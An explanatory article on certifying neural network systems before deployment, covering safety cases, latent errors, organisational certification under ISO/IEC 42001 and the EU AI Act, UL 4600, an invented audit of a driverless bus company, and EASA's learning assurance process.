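# Certifying neural network systems before deployment through organisational practice and testing

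## What does it mean to certify a neural network system?

To certify a neural network system, an authority or an independent body checks the system, or the organisation behind it, against written requirements and issues a formal statement that it meets them. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program gives acceptable answers on a collection of examples. Engineers use such networks to spot pedestrians in camera images, advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft and write text. The system is the network together with the sensors, ordinary software and people it depends on. The software prepares the network's inputs and acts on its outputs, and the people decide when it is good enough to use.

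Aviation and rail have certified systems before deployment for decades, but they developed their methods for machines and for software that people write line by line.

### What a certificate states and who issues it

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing, inspection and approval, reserves "certification" for a statement by a third party, meaning someone who is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the object as a user. When the maker issues such a statement about its own product, it is called a "declaration". Checks by an outside consultant whom the maker controls still count as the maker's own. "Accreditation" is a statement that the certifier is competent and impartial. Other sources use "certification" more loosely. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus,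 Renault, the French railway SNCF and other organisations, uses it even where no outside authority takes part.

A certificate attests only that an object meets specified requirements within a stated scope. If no requirement covers fog, the certificate can be accurate even for a car whose perception system fails in fog. According to ISO/IEC, a certificate does not by itself create a legal guarantee. The issuer can also suspend or withdraw it.

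Assurance is the planned work (reviews, analyses, tests) that produces justified confidence in a system. A company can do a great deal of assurance without ever holding a certificate, or hold a certificate without having done the work. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a British government body, warns of certifiers granting certificates without compliance, and of a "race to the bottom" that would encourage this.

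Who issues the statement depends on the industry. In civil aviation, a public authority issues it, either the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). For cars, Delseny and colleagues explain that a new model as a whole must conform to national and international rules, but nobody certifies individual pieces of equipment. Manufacturers also voluntarily adopt standards such as ISO 26262, which deals with failures of electronics and software. In rail, an independent assessor examines the system before the applicant can seek safety approval.

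The European Union's AI Act combines self-assessment with outside assessment. Under the original 2024 text, still shown on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a company that makes a biometric system and fully applies the official technical standards may either assess the system itself or use a "notified body", an officially designated assessor. If the standards do not exist, it must use the notified body. For the other listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, the company assesses its own system. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. A substantial modification of the system requires a new assessment. Legislators amended the Act, including Article 43, in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with later updates, explains that they also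 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late.

### Certifying an organisation, a process or a product

An organisation's certificate attests that the company has certain routines, such as procedures for handling complaints or controlling changes, and that auditors found people following them. *What is certification?* (2021), from IAF, the former international forum of accreditation bodies, notes that the word "certification" most often brings to mind two standards of this kind, ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 14001 for environmental management. The first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act, from October 2026, also concerns management systems, in this case the quality management system of companies that provide AI, and the other standards were then still in development, according to the European Parliament briefing.

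Process certification attests that the developers of a particular system carried out a prescribed series of steps. Most current safety standards work this way. Aviation standards, for example, require more rigorous development where failure would be more dangerous. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and rate how bad the loss of each would be, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". They use these ratings, along with any protection that the system's architecture provides, to assign a development assurance level from E to A, with A the most demanding. The level grades the rigour of the development work, though people sometimes misread it as a measured failure rate.

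A product certificate attests that the product itself has certain properties. In 2016 the FAA began an initiative called Overarching Properties to find a minimum set. As of 2019 there were three: the intended functions are correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want ("intent"), the implementation is correct under foreseeable operating conditions ("correctness"), and any part of the implementation that those functions do not need has no unacceptable effect on safety ("innocuity"). Developers remain free to choose how they build the product, which is attractive for a new technology. Paul, Prince and colleagues have developed the approach for aerospace systems with machine learning in a report for the FAA. Delseny and colleagues see a weak point in the difficulty of proving that the chosen properties cover everything that certification should achieve.

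Evidence about an organisation bears much less directly on whether a car or aircraft is safe in use than evidence about the product itself. Inferring that a product is safe from an organisation's certificate requires assuming that good routines led to good work on this project, and that good work led to a good result. Product evidence doesn't require those assumptions, but it covers only the properties that somebody thought to check.

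### The safety case

A safety case ties such evidence together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Here is an invented one for a small driverless bus:

- Claim: on its approved route, the bus stops for any pedestrian in its path.
- Argument: it fails to stop only if the camera network misses the pedestrian and a laser scanner with separate software misses the same pedestrian.
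- Evidence: test results for the network and the scanner, and an analysis showing that no single cause blinds both.

The middle line is the most important because test reports prove little until somebody explains why the results, taken together, support the claim. A critic can then challenge that reasoning, in this case by pointing out that heavy rain might well blind both devices. Slides from NASA (2024) outline an argument with the same structure for systems with learned components. The component specifications and assumptions about the environment together support the safety requirements, and a separate argument covers the independence of the parts.

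Judging whether a system is "acceptably safe" requires a standard. European rail law allows three ways to show acceptable safety, which Delseny and colleagues set out. The applicant can comply with a recognised code of practice, show that the system adds no risk compared with a similar existing one, or analyse the risk explicitly. Comparison is awkward for a network that takes over a train driver's job, because the closest existing equivalent is a person.

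The words "on its approved route" also matter, because they begin to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a system is designed and approved to work. For example, a 2020 United Nations regulation restricts automated lane keeping to roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic, at no more than 60 km/h. A narrow domain makes the claim easier to support, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that EASA expects stable and robust behaviour across the entire domain, including in rare situations. That expectation is hard to meet when people describe the domain in terms of roads and speeds but the network receives pixels.

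### What "latent" means

The idea of latent failures comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. His paper *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990) distinguishes two ways people contribute to disasters. People at the controls, such as pilots, train drivers and control room staff, usually commit active failures, which have an immediate bad effect. Latent failures are decisions or actions, typically by designers, managers or regulators, whose damaging effects stay dormant until they combine with a local trigger. Reason compared them to pathogens that live in the body long before any illness.

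One of Reason's cases was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. The crew made the mistake, but it was overworked and understaffed, and managers were pressing it to keep to a tight schedule for docking at Dover. An American nuclear industry institute had also traced 180 significant events to 387 root causes, and Reason calculated that operators initiated only about 8% of them. That share depends on how the institute defined its categories, but operators would rank first only under a very different classification.

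Ten years later, in *Human error*, Reason (2000) wrote of latent "conditions" instead. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move. An accident happens only when holes in many slices line up. He added that the decisions that create latent conditions may be mistaken but need not be. A latent error is a latent condition created by a mistake. In a neural network system, it is a mistake in data, model, software, design or management that has not yet caused a visible failure.

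Several terms sound similar to "latent error" but mean something else. In ISO 26262, a "latent fault" is a fault that does no harm alone, that no safety mechanism detects and that the driver does not notice, so it becomes dangerous only when another fault occurs. A typical example is a backup sensor that has stopped working, whereas a latent error may exist without anything having broken. An undiscovered software bug is one kind of latent error, the kind found in code. In machine learning, "error" often means how far a model's answers are from the right ones. If developers know that a network gets 2% of its test images wrong, that error rate is not latent.

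The driverless bus can supply four examples, again invented.

Suppose the people who labelled a neural network's training images marked wheelchair users as cyclists. The network learns this mistake and predicts that wheelchair users will move at cycling speed. If the same people labelled the test images, the tests will score the "cyclist" classification as correct.

Now suppose the developers collected all their images between April and September. No single item is wrong, but the network has not been trained on images of snow or a low winter sun. Car makers wrote a companion to ISO 26262, on the "safety of the intended function", to cover hazards like this, where harm occurs although no component has failed.

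The code around the network can contain numerical faults. For example, the software might store distances in centimetres as 16-bit signed integers, which cannot exceed 32,767. At 328 metres, the stored distance would wrap round to a negative number, and the braking software would treat the object as touching the bumper and brake the bus hard in traffic. Tests in a yard 200 metres long would miss this fault because the distances there are too short to trigger it.

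The last example is a rule in the company's release procedure that lets a project manager override a failed test when the launch date is less than a week away. The data and code could be flawless today, and no test of the bus would reveal the problem. The rule resembles the Zeebrugge schedule, and it can let any of the other mistakes through.

### Why methods for certifying code do not transfer to weights

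The main aviation standard for software, DO-178C, rests on two ideas familiar to programmers in other fields. One is traceability. Developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace the code and tests back to the requirements, so that every piece of code serves a requirement. For example, a bus may be required to brake if it is moving and an obstacle is within ten metres. A programmer writes this as an if-statement with two conditions, and a reviewer can find that statement in the code.

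The other idea is coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests exercised. Level A software must meet modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough for the braking rule. In one, both conditions hold and the bus brakes. In each of the other two, a different condition fails and the bus does not brake. If no test has reached some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

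In a neural network, no particular weight corresponds to a requirement such as detecting pedestrians. The program that runs the network only multiplies, adds and applies a simple function many times over. Engineers can certify that program by the usual methods, but it would be the same program if the weights recognised cats, so certifying it does not show that the network detects pedestrians. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report on neural networks in aviation that describes the link between requirements and implementation as now "statistical rather than deterministic".

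Coverage criteria such as MC/DC also work poorly for neural networks. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, examined MC/DC under two common choices of the simple function each neuron applies. If it is a smooth curve such as the inverse tangent, the network has no branches, and a single test achieves full coverage. If it is the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, every neuron is a branch. The number of branch combinations then grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Cheng and colleagues judge the criterion almost intractable. A network with 300 such neurons, which is very small by current standards, has up to 2^300 combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. If MC/DC is instead read as requiring only that each branch go both ways, a modest set of tests may well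 satisfy it. But a network with useless weights could also pass, so passing would again be weak evidence that the network works.

A neural network with frozen weights and fixed arithmetic gives the same output each time it receives the same input. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* holds that trained networks lack this repeatability, and the FAA, in a research plan, likewise considers repeatable testing unsuitable for many AI technologies. That is true of systems that choose their outputs partly at random or go on learning in use. Testing a frozen network is hard because a correct answer on one image guarantees little about the next, since no readable rule connects the two.

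The specification is also partly missing. Nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like, so training examples partly replace written requirements. Cheng and colleagues found that examples determine behaviour only loosely. They trained several networks of different sizes on the same data to predict motion on a highway, after checking that the data contained none of the risky driving they wanted to rule out. Then they computed the highest sideways speed each network could output when another vehicle was on the car's left. It was about 0.5 metres per second for a network with four layers of 20 neurons, and 2.1 metres per second for one with 25 neurons per layer. Auditing the training data would not have revealed this difference.

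Existing standards do not cover the activities that determine what a network does, such as collecting and labelling data and choosing a model. Aviation bodies are working on a replacement called learning assurance, which applies assurance to the data, training and verification of a learned model. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE started in 2019. In slides from August 2025, the committee gave June 2026 as the target for its main standard (SAE International, 2025). EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

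### Two sources of requirements

Pre-deployment certification draws evidence from the organisation, engineering, design and tests before the system enters use, and its requirements come largely from thinking about what could go wrong. Incident-driven certification bases its requirements, tests or conditions for renewal on the analysis of accidents and near misses. Investigators and public databases have records of many of these incidents.

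A requirement can come from an incident and still be checked before deployment, although the names suggest a before and an after. For example, if one operator's bus hits a wheelchair user at dusk, an authority can demand that every new bus, from any maker, pass a reconstruction of that scene before it carries a passenger.

Reason's work supports both approaches. He called accident reports the minimum form of feedback and complained in 1990 that they bring "too little and too late", because the events that safety managers want to prevent have already happened. Yet in 2000 he insisted that without detailed analysis of mishaps and near misses, nobody can find the situations that repeatedly lead people into error. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that, across the field, what an analysis finds depends on the investigator's idea of how accidents happen.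 An investigator who examined only the crew of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* would have written a rule about checking doors, while one who also examined the managers might have written a rule about staffing.

The case for acting before an accident depends on people being able to find latent failures in advance. Reason acknowledged this in 1990, writing that his comparison with pathogens would fail if people could identify latent failures only in hindsight. He wanted general indicators of a system's health, and proof that they correlate with accidents across many kinds of system. By 2000 he was stating without qualification that people can find and remedy latent conditions in advance. He supported this with studies of aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres, which have few accidents and constantly rehearse failure, rather than with the indicators he had wanted.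 Those studies concern people and procedures, and they do not show how well anyone can find a mistake in a million labelled images.

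## What must an organisation show about its own practice?

To earn a certificate for its practice, an organisation has to show that it has rules for safety work and that its staff follow them. The rules usually belong to one of two kinds of system. A safety management system consists of the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to find, reduce and monitor safety risks. A quality management system consists of documented procedures for making sure products meet requirements. Many companies run the two together, but a company with a good quality system can still build an unsafe bus if one of the requirements is wrong.

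Safety culture is how people habitually treat safety when it conflicts with something else they want, such as an early launch. No document contains it, so auditors and researchers estimate it from interviews, questionnaires and records of past decisions.

### Seven policies that count as evidence

Each of these policies targets a particular kind of latent error and leaves records that an auditor can inspect.

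| Policy | Latent error it should prevent | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Named responsibility for safety | A known hazard stays open because each team thinks another team owns it | The owner and deadline beside each entry in the hazard list |
| Authority to stop a release | A system goes out with a failed test because the launch date is close | Release records, and cases where somebody used the authority |
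| Independence of reviewers | Reviewers share the developers' blind spot, or keep quiet about a fault | Reporting lines, who pays the reviewers, written disagreements |
| Staff competence | Labellers make a mistake they never learned to recognise | Training records, and samples of finished work |
| Hazard reporting without punishment | An employee notices a mistake and hides it | Reports, the response to each, and what happened to the person who reported |
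| Supplier control | A bought dataset or model contains a flaw that the buyer never looks for | Contracts, acceptance tests, notices of changes |
| Change approval | A new version makes old test results worthless | The change log, and the tests that staff repeated |

Naming one person as responsible for safety is rarely enough, because whoever manages a risk should not be the only one checking it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models divides the work into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department. At the driverless bus company, the board might oversee the risks, the head of perception might own the risk of missed pedestrians, a risk office might track it, and internal auditors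 might check the work of all three. The code also requires resources for these roles, including computing power. A head of safety who has to borrow computing time from the product team will struggle to retest a network that team wants to ship.

Some of this evidence is ambiguous. If nobody has ever used the authority to stop a release, every release may have been ready, or people may have been afraid to use it. Similarly, a short list of hazard reports may mean that there were few hazards or that people didn't report them. An auditor can compare the list with the engineers' own log of repairs. If the engineers fixed forty faults last year and reported only two, most faults are going unreported.

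Controlling suppliers has become harder because companies now build on models that others trained. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, requires a written agreement between the company that provides a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering information, technical access and other help. It exempts suppliers of free, open-source components unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that uses a free image-processing library therefore has no right under this rule to the author's help in finding flaws.

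Change approval matters more for networks than for ordinary software. Suppose the bus company corrects the labels for wheelchair users in its training data and retrains the network. Every weight may change, and the network could become worse at recognising cyclists. An auditor should check whether the staff repeated the cyclist tests as well as the wheelchair tests.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

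ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from an American accreditation body, describes it as a model for setting up, running and continually improving such a system. The system's design depends on the organisation's size, objectives and role, so a bank that buys a credit-scoring model and the company that trained it could both be certified for quite different routines. Each must assess its risks and the possible effects of its AI systems on people, list which of the standard's controls it applies, and justify leaving out the others.

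Certification bodies, not ISO, audit and certify organisations, and accreditation bodies such as ANAB check the certifiers. ISO (2025) added requirements for the certifiers' competence, consistency and reliability in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006. Buyers should still check who accredited the certifier. Readynez's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification and Accreditation*, a training company's guide, warns that some bodies offer audits without accreditation, and that a certificate for a narrow advisory service gives no assurance about the rest of a company's AI products.

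Even a certificate with a wide scope covers a management system, not a model. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard with the AI Act, which concerns the development and use of individual systems. BSI, itself a certifier, states that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. The standard also sets no limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss. The bus company could replace its pedestrian detector the day after the certificate arrived, and the certificate would remain valid as long as the company followed its own procedure for changes.

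### Quality management under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists thirteen things it must include. They include procedures for design, testing, modifications, data management (including labelling), monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, as well as a framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. Most of the seven policies above fit under one of the thirteen items. But no item mentions authority to stop a release or protection for employees who report hazards, although EU whistleblower law separately protects people who report breaches of the Act.

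Where the Act requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, the European Commission's *Annex VII* requires it to review the company's quality system and, separately, the technical documentation of each AI system. The notified body can get full access to the training and test data where relevant, demand further tests, and run its own if the company's tests don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed. If the training data fall short of the requirements, the company must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body audits the company periodically and may test the system again during those audits.

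The many providers who assess themselves must meet Article 17's requirements and keep records, but no outsider has to check their compliance or their records before launch.

The amending law postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside approval under certain EU laws, such as medical devices. It also exempts systems already on the market by those dates until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers new units of the same model, so a company could sell one copy of a badly managed hiring system in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers for years.

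Article 17's quality management duty does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which are covered by their own EU laws. Those laws will eventually incorporate the Act's requirements for the systems themselves, such as data quality and human oversight. They are not due to incorporate the quality management duty, though legislators included it for machinery.

Standards turn these duties into requirements an auditor can check. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the first one, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission listed it in the Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. EN 18286 is a standard about management, so the claim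 in CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), that it "changes everything" is too strong. The October 2025 draft, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements and relies on companion standards for subjects such as risk management.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the risk management standard was out for comment in May 2026. Another draft, prEN 18285, should guide the assessors. VDE, a German engineering association, expects it to set out the phases of an assessment and the type of evidence for each requirement. Outsiders have found it hard to follow how such standards are developed. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in a late November notice, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

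### UL 4600 and its safety performance indicators

UL 4600 starts from the safety case. UL, an American safety standards organisation, developed it for autonomous vehicles with the engineer Philip Koopman. The March 2023 edition runs to 291 pages (UL, 2023). UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard prescribes topics that a safety case must address but leaves the technology to the developer. "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Koopman added that developers need to address only the items that matter for their vehicle, and that the standard is long so that they don't miss one.

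UL states that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for safety, no acceptable level of risk and no rules for road testing. Two bus companies could conform to it while disagreeing about how many injuries per million kilometres are tolerable.

ANSI/UL 4600's most useful contribution to organisational evidence is the safety performance indicator, a measurement tied to a particular claim in the safety case, with a threshold beyond which the claim no longer holds. *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020), a set of introductory slides, describes using these indicators to check whether the system is behaving safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether the data from the field look as expected.

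A company can check the assumptions in its safety case against operating records. The driverless bus's safety case assumed that no single cause would blind both the camera network and the laser scanner. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both devices should miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters, or 0.2 times in 200,000. Staff then compare the bus's records with roadside video of 200,000 encounters and find four pedestrians that both devices missed. If the misses were independent, the chance of four or more would be below one in 10,000. The independence claim has failed, even if all four pedestrians were unhurt, and the company has to find out why.

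An organisation that keeps such indicators gives an auditor better evidence than a policy does, because the auditor can ask when an indicator last crossed its threshold and what the organisation did in response. But somebody has to choose the indicator and pay for the check. In this example, neither device recorded the cases that both missed, so a company that relied on the bus's own data would have counted none.

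### One audit, from documents to correction

The draft of EN 18286 defines an audit as a systematic and independent process for obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively. In practice, the result depends a lot on whom the auditor talks to and which records they open. In the invented example of the bus company, the release procedure used to let a project manager override a failed test in the last week before launch. Suppose the company has since changed the procedure so that only the head of safety may accept a failed test, and an auditor arrives to check.

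The auditor starts with the documents and finds nothing wrong with them. The new rule is there, it agrees with the head of safety's job description, and the board has approved it.

The auditor then interviews staff one at a time and asks two test engineers what happened the last time a test failed late, because most people would say yes if asked "Do you follow the procedure?" One of the engineers mentions that the head of safety was on leave in August and that the project manager kept things moving.

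The company made 60 releases in the past year, and the auditor has time to examine ten. Suppose three of the 60 broke the rule. A random sample of ten would miss all three with probability

(50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.57.

Even a random sample of 30 would miss them about 12% of the time. The auditor therefore follows up the engineer's remark and asks for every release from August, plus a few others chosen at random. Three of the August releases have a failed braking test and only the project manager's signature.

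The auditor reports this as a nonconformity, the standard term for a failure to fulfil a requirement. The report quotes the rule, identifies the three releases and describes the missing signature, but gives no opinion about the manager's character.

The company must first withdraw any of the three releases that are still running and repeat the braking tests. These steps repair the damage, but the draft defines a "corrective action" as one that eliminates the cause and prevents recurrence. The company finds that the head of safety had no deputy and that the release software accepted any manager's signature, so it appoints a deputy and changes the software. Three months later the auditor returns, examines every release since, and asks the project manager to try to sign one. The software rejects the signature, and the auditor closes the finding.

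This audit went well, but it would still have missed the wheelchair users labelled as cyclists. If the auditor had looked at labelling, the records might have shown that two people labelled each image independently and agreed 99% of the time. If both had followed the same mistaken instruction, they would have agreed on the wrong label.

### Does good practice yield safe products?

Much of the research on whether well-run organisations make safer products comes from older industries and measures injuries to workers, so it is only indirect evidence.

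The results for management certificates are mixed. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a former standard for managing health and safety at work. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek the certificate, and certification then reduced injury and illness cases by about 20%. Quality certificates appear to do less for safety. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared ISO 9001 adopters with similar non-adopters among nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Injury rates at the adopters declined slightly, but total injury costs did not. Neither study could assign certificates at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of manager who seeks certification.

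*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26%. This is good evidence that outside scrutiny can prevent harm. But the inspectors looked for hazards in the workplace and could impose fines, which is very different from reviewing management procedures.

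Safety culture scores predict injuries less well than the correlation between the two suggests. Researchers usually measure "safety climate", the employees' shared view of how seriously their organisation takes safety. In *Safety climate and injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) pooled earlier studies to compare how well climate predicts later injuries with how well injuries predict later climate. Injuries were the better predictor. Part of the correlation therefore seems to arise because employees think less of their employer's safety after somebody gets hurt. A certifier who takes a high score as a sign that accidents are unlikely may only be learning that the company has had none recently.

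Auditors also don't always report what they see. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before and when the supplier paid for the audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, where the plant chose and paid its auditor, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of plants, the experimenters assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and the plants then polluted less. In ISO/IEC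 42001 audits, as in the usual Gujarat system, the company chooses and pays its certifier, although accreditation provides some check.

So the assumption has some support, but the effects are modest. A reduction of 10 or 20% is worth having in a factory, but it can't support a claim that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours, the usual target for airliners. ISO/IEC 42001 is also so recent that there are few years of accident records to test it against.

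### The objection that audits reward paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often check an organisation's system of control instead of the work itself, and that organisations respond by producing whatever is easy to audit. If he is right, certification may favour companies that are good at producing documents.

A safety case can become mere paperwork, so UL 4600 has this weakness as much as management certificates do. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all fourteen people on board died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because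 it had flown for thirty years. The design flaws behind the fire had been present for decades, and the safety case was the best chance to find them.

High-reliability organisations are those that do dangerous work with few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers, based on observation at sea. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could suspend flight operations without first asking a superior, and had a duty to do so on seeing a danger. Sailors who turned out to be wrong were not punished, and those who were right often received public praise. Authority to stop work and reporting without punishment were habits on these ships. By watching people work, an observer can tell whether such practices are habits or exist only in documents.

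The reply is only half convincing as a defence of certification. The researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so they could not show that failing organisations lack the same habits. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, found in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the American nuclear weapons command, which had strict discipline and no accidental detonations, had come close to disaster several times. Observation at sea also takes far longer than the few days an auditor usually has.

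Even in a few days, an auditor can test how staff work as well as read documents. With management's consent, the auditor could slip a batch of wrongly labelled images into the bus company's queue and record who notices, whether they report it, and whether anyone delays the release.

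## How do software quality procedures change when behaviour is learned from data?

Engineers who build a neural network keep most of their usual quality procedures but extend them, reviewing training images as well as code and archiving old weights along with old versions of the program. Because nobody can tell how a network will behave by reading its weights, they also need substitutes for the checks that depend on reading code.

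### The first attempts

In the 1990s Aston University and Lloyd's Register, a British company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial systems, wrote guidelines to help software assessors evaluate neural networks. Nabney, Paven and colleagues explain in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* that the data becomes part of the program and needs the same control as other project documents. They advised developers to train each network several times from different random starting points, record the random numbers so that others could repeat the work, and compare the result with simpler models. In use, the system should check for inputs unlike its training data.

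Nabney and colleagues tried the guidelines on two real projects. Questar, a product already in clinical use, monitored sleep from the brain's electrical activity. Its developers had tested it on 7,200 samples but set its performance targets only at the end of the project. It also had no check for unfamiliar signals, although its tendency to classify them as wakefulness was known. The other project, an engine controller, relied on an untested assumption about measurement noise. The researchers concluded that developers generally neglected documentation, specification and the testing of assumptions, and found few objective tests of whether data was good enough.

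Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, began with the finished network instead of how it was built. They asked for evidence that it performs the intended function, behaves predictably and repeatably even while it learns, tolerates faulty inputs and never produces a hazardous output. To show that the network performs the intended function, they wanted engineers to analyse its internals, because they thought probing it from outside would not be enough.

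Much of this survives in current aviation guidance, which includes control of data, repeatable training, checks for unfamiliar inputs and tests with faulty inputs. Kurd and Kelly suggested that a network might learn during development but not in use, and EASA now does not accept systems that keep learning in use. But regulators have not required developers to read a network's function from its weights to gain approval. They rely mostly on tests with data that developers kept out of training, the kind of evidence Kurd and Kelly considered insufficient.

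### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up the right side, testing each level against the matching requirements. EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024) adds a second dip in the middle for data and training, which turns the V into a W. "Level 1" systems assist people and "Level 2" systems work alongside them. These levels are unrelated to the development assurance levels A to E.

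The paper sets objectives for each step and asks the applicant, the company seeking approval, to document how it met them.

| Step | Latent error it targets | Record the certifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A need that nobody wrote down | The plan for learning assurance, the checked requirements, the quality rules for data |
| Operational design domain | A real condition missing from the list | Each parameter with its range, and the experts' review |
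| Data management | Wrong labels, gaps, test images that leaked into training | Sources, labelling rules, every change to the data, an analysis of gaps |
| Training | A network that memorised its examples, or a lucky result that nobody can repeat | Settings, training curves, results on validation data |
| Verification of learning | Failures on new, noisy or unusual inputs | Test results for each requirement |
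| Conversion to the deployed model | A deployed network that behaves differently from the tested one | A list of conversions, the allowed differences, a comparison of outputs |
| Integration | A mismatch between the network and its camera or computer | Test results on the target computer and with the real interfaces |

**Requirements.** Engineers still break down the requirements for the whole aircraft until some of them apply to the network. They now also set requirements for the data, such as its resolution, its origin and how people label it. Development then creates others that nobody foresaw, called derived requirements. Suppose the driverless bus company shrinks every camera image to 640 pixels across to speed up training. With a wide-angle lens, a pedestrian 100 metres away would then be about five pixels tall. The 640-pixel width is a derived requirement, and the company has to report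 it to its safety engineers, who may have assumed that the bus could detect pedestrians at that distance.

**Operational design domain.** EASA distinguishes the conditions in which the whole system operates from those for which developers design the network. The network's conditions include some that matter only to a camera, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Limits can depend on one another, so a bus might be allowed 30 km/h on a dry road but only 15 km/h in rain. The network's domain may be narrower than the system's if the network performs badly in some conditions, which something else must then handle. Occasionally it is wider, because examples from beyond a limit can help a network perform well near it.

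**Data management.** After collecting, labelling and cleaning the data, developers divide it into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between versions of the network, and they should reserve the test set for verification. All three sets have to be complete, with no part of the domain missing, and representative, with conditions in realistic proportions. A thousand images from each month would be complete by month, but not representative if the bus carried most of its passengers in summer.

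Checking completeness is difficult. One method divides the domain into boxes, such as "rain, dusk, 10 to 20 metres", and counts the images in each. This works for conditions people can list, but they cannot list every background that might appear behind a pedestrian. According to EASA, a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis spent two years looking for concrete learning assurance methods. Drawing on that project, the concept paper concludes that people have to assess completeness case by case, usually with a lot of expert judgement.

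Labels need their own check. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector for which outside companies labelled images in batches, following precise instructions. The developers checked a random sample from each batch. Sampling catches careless labelling but, as with the mislabelled wheelchair users, may not catch a mistake in the instructions.

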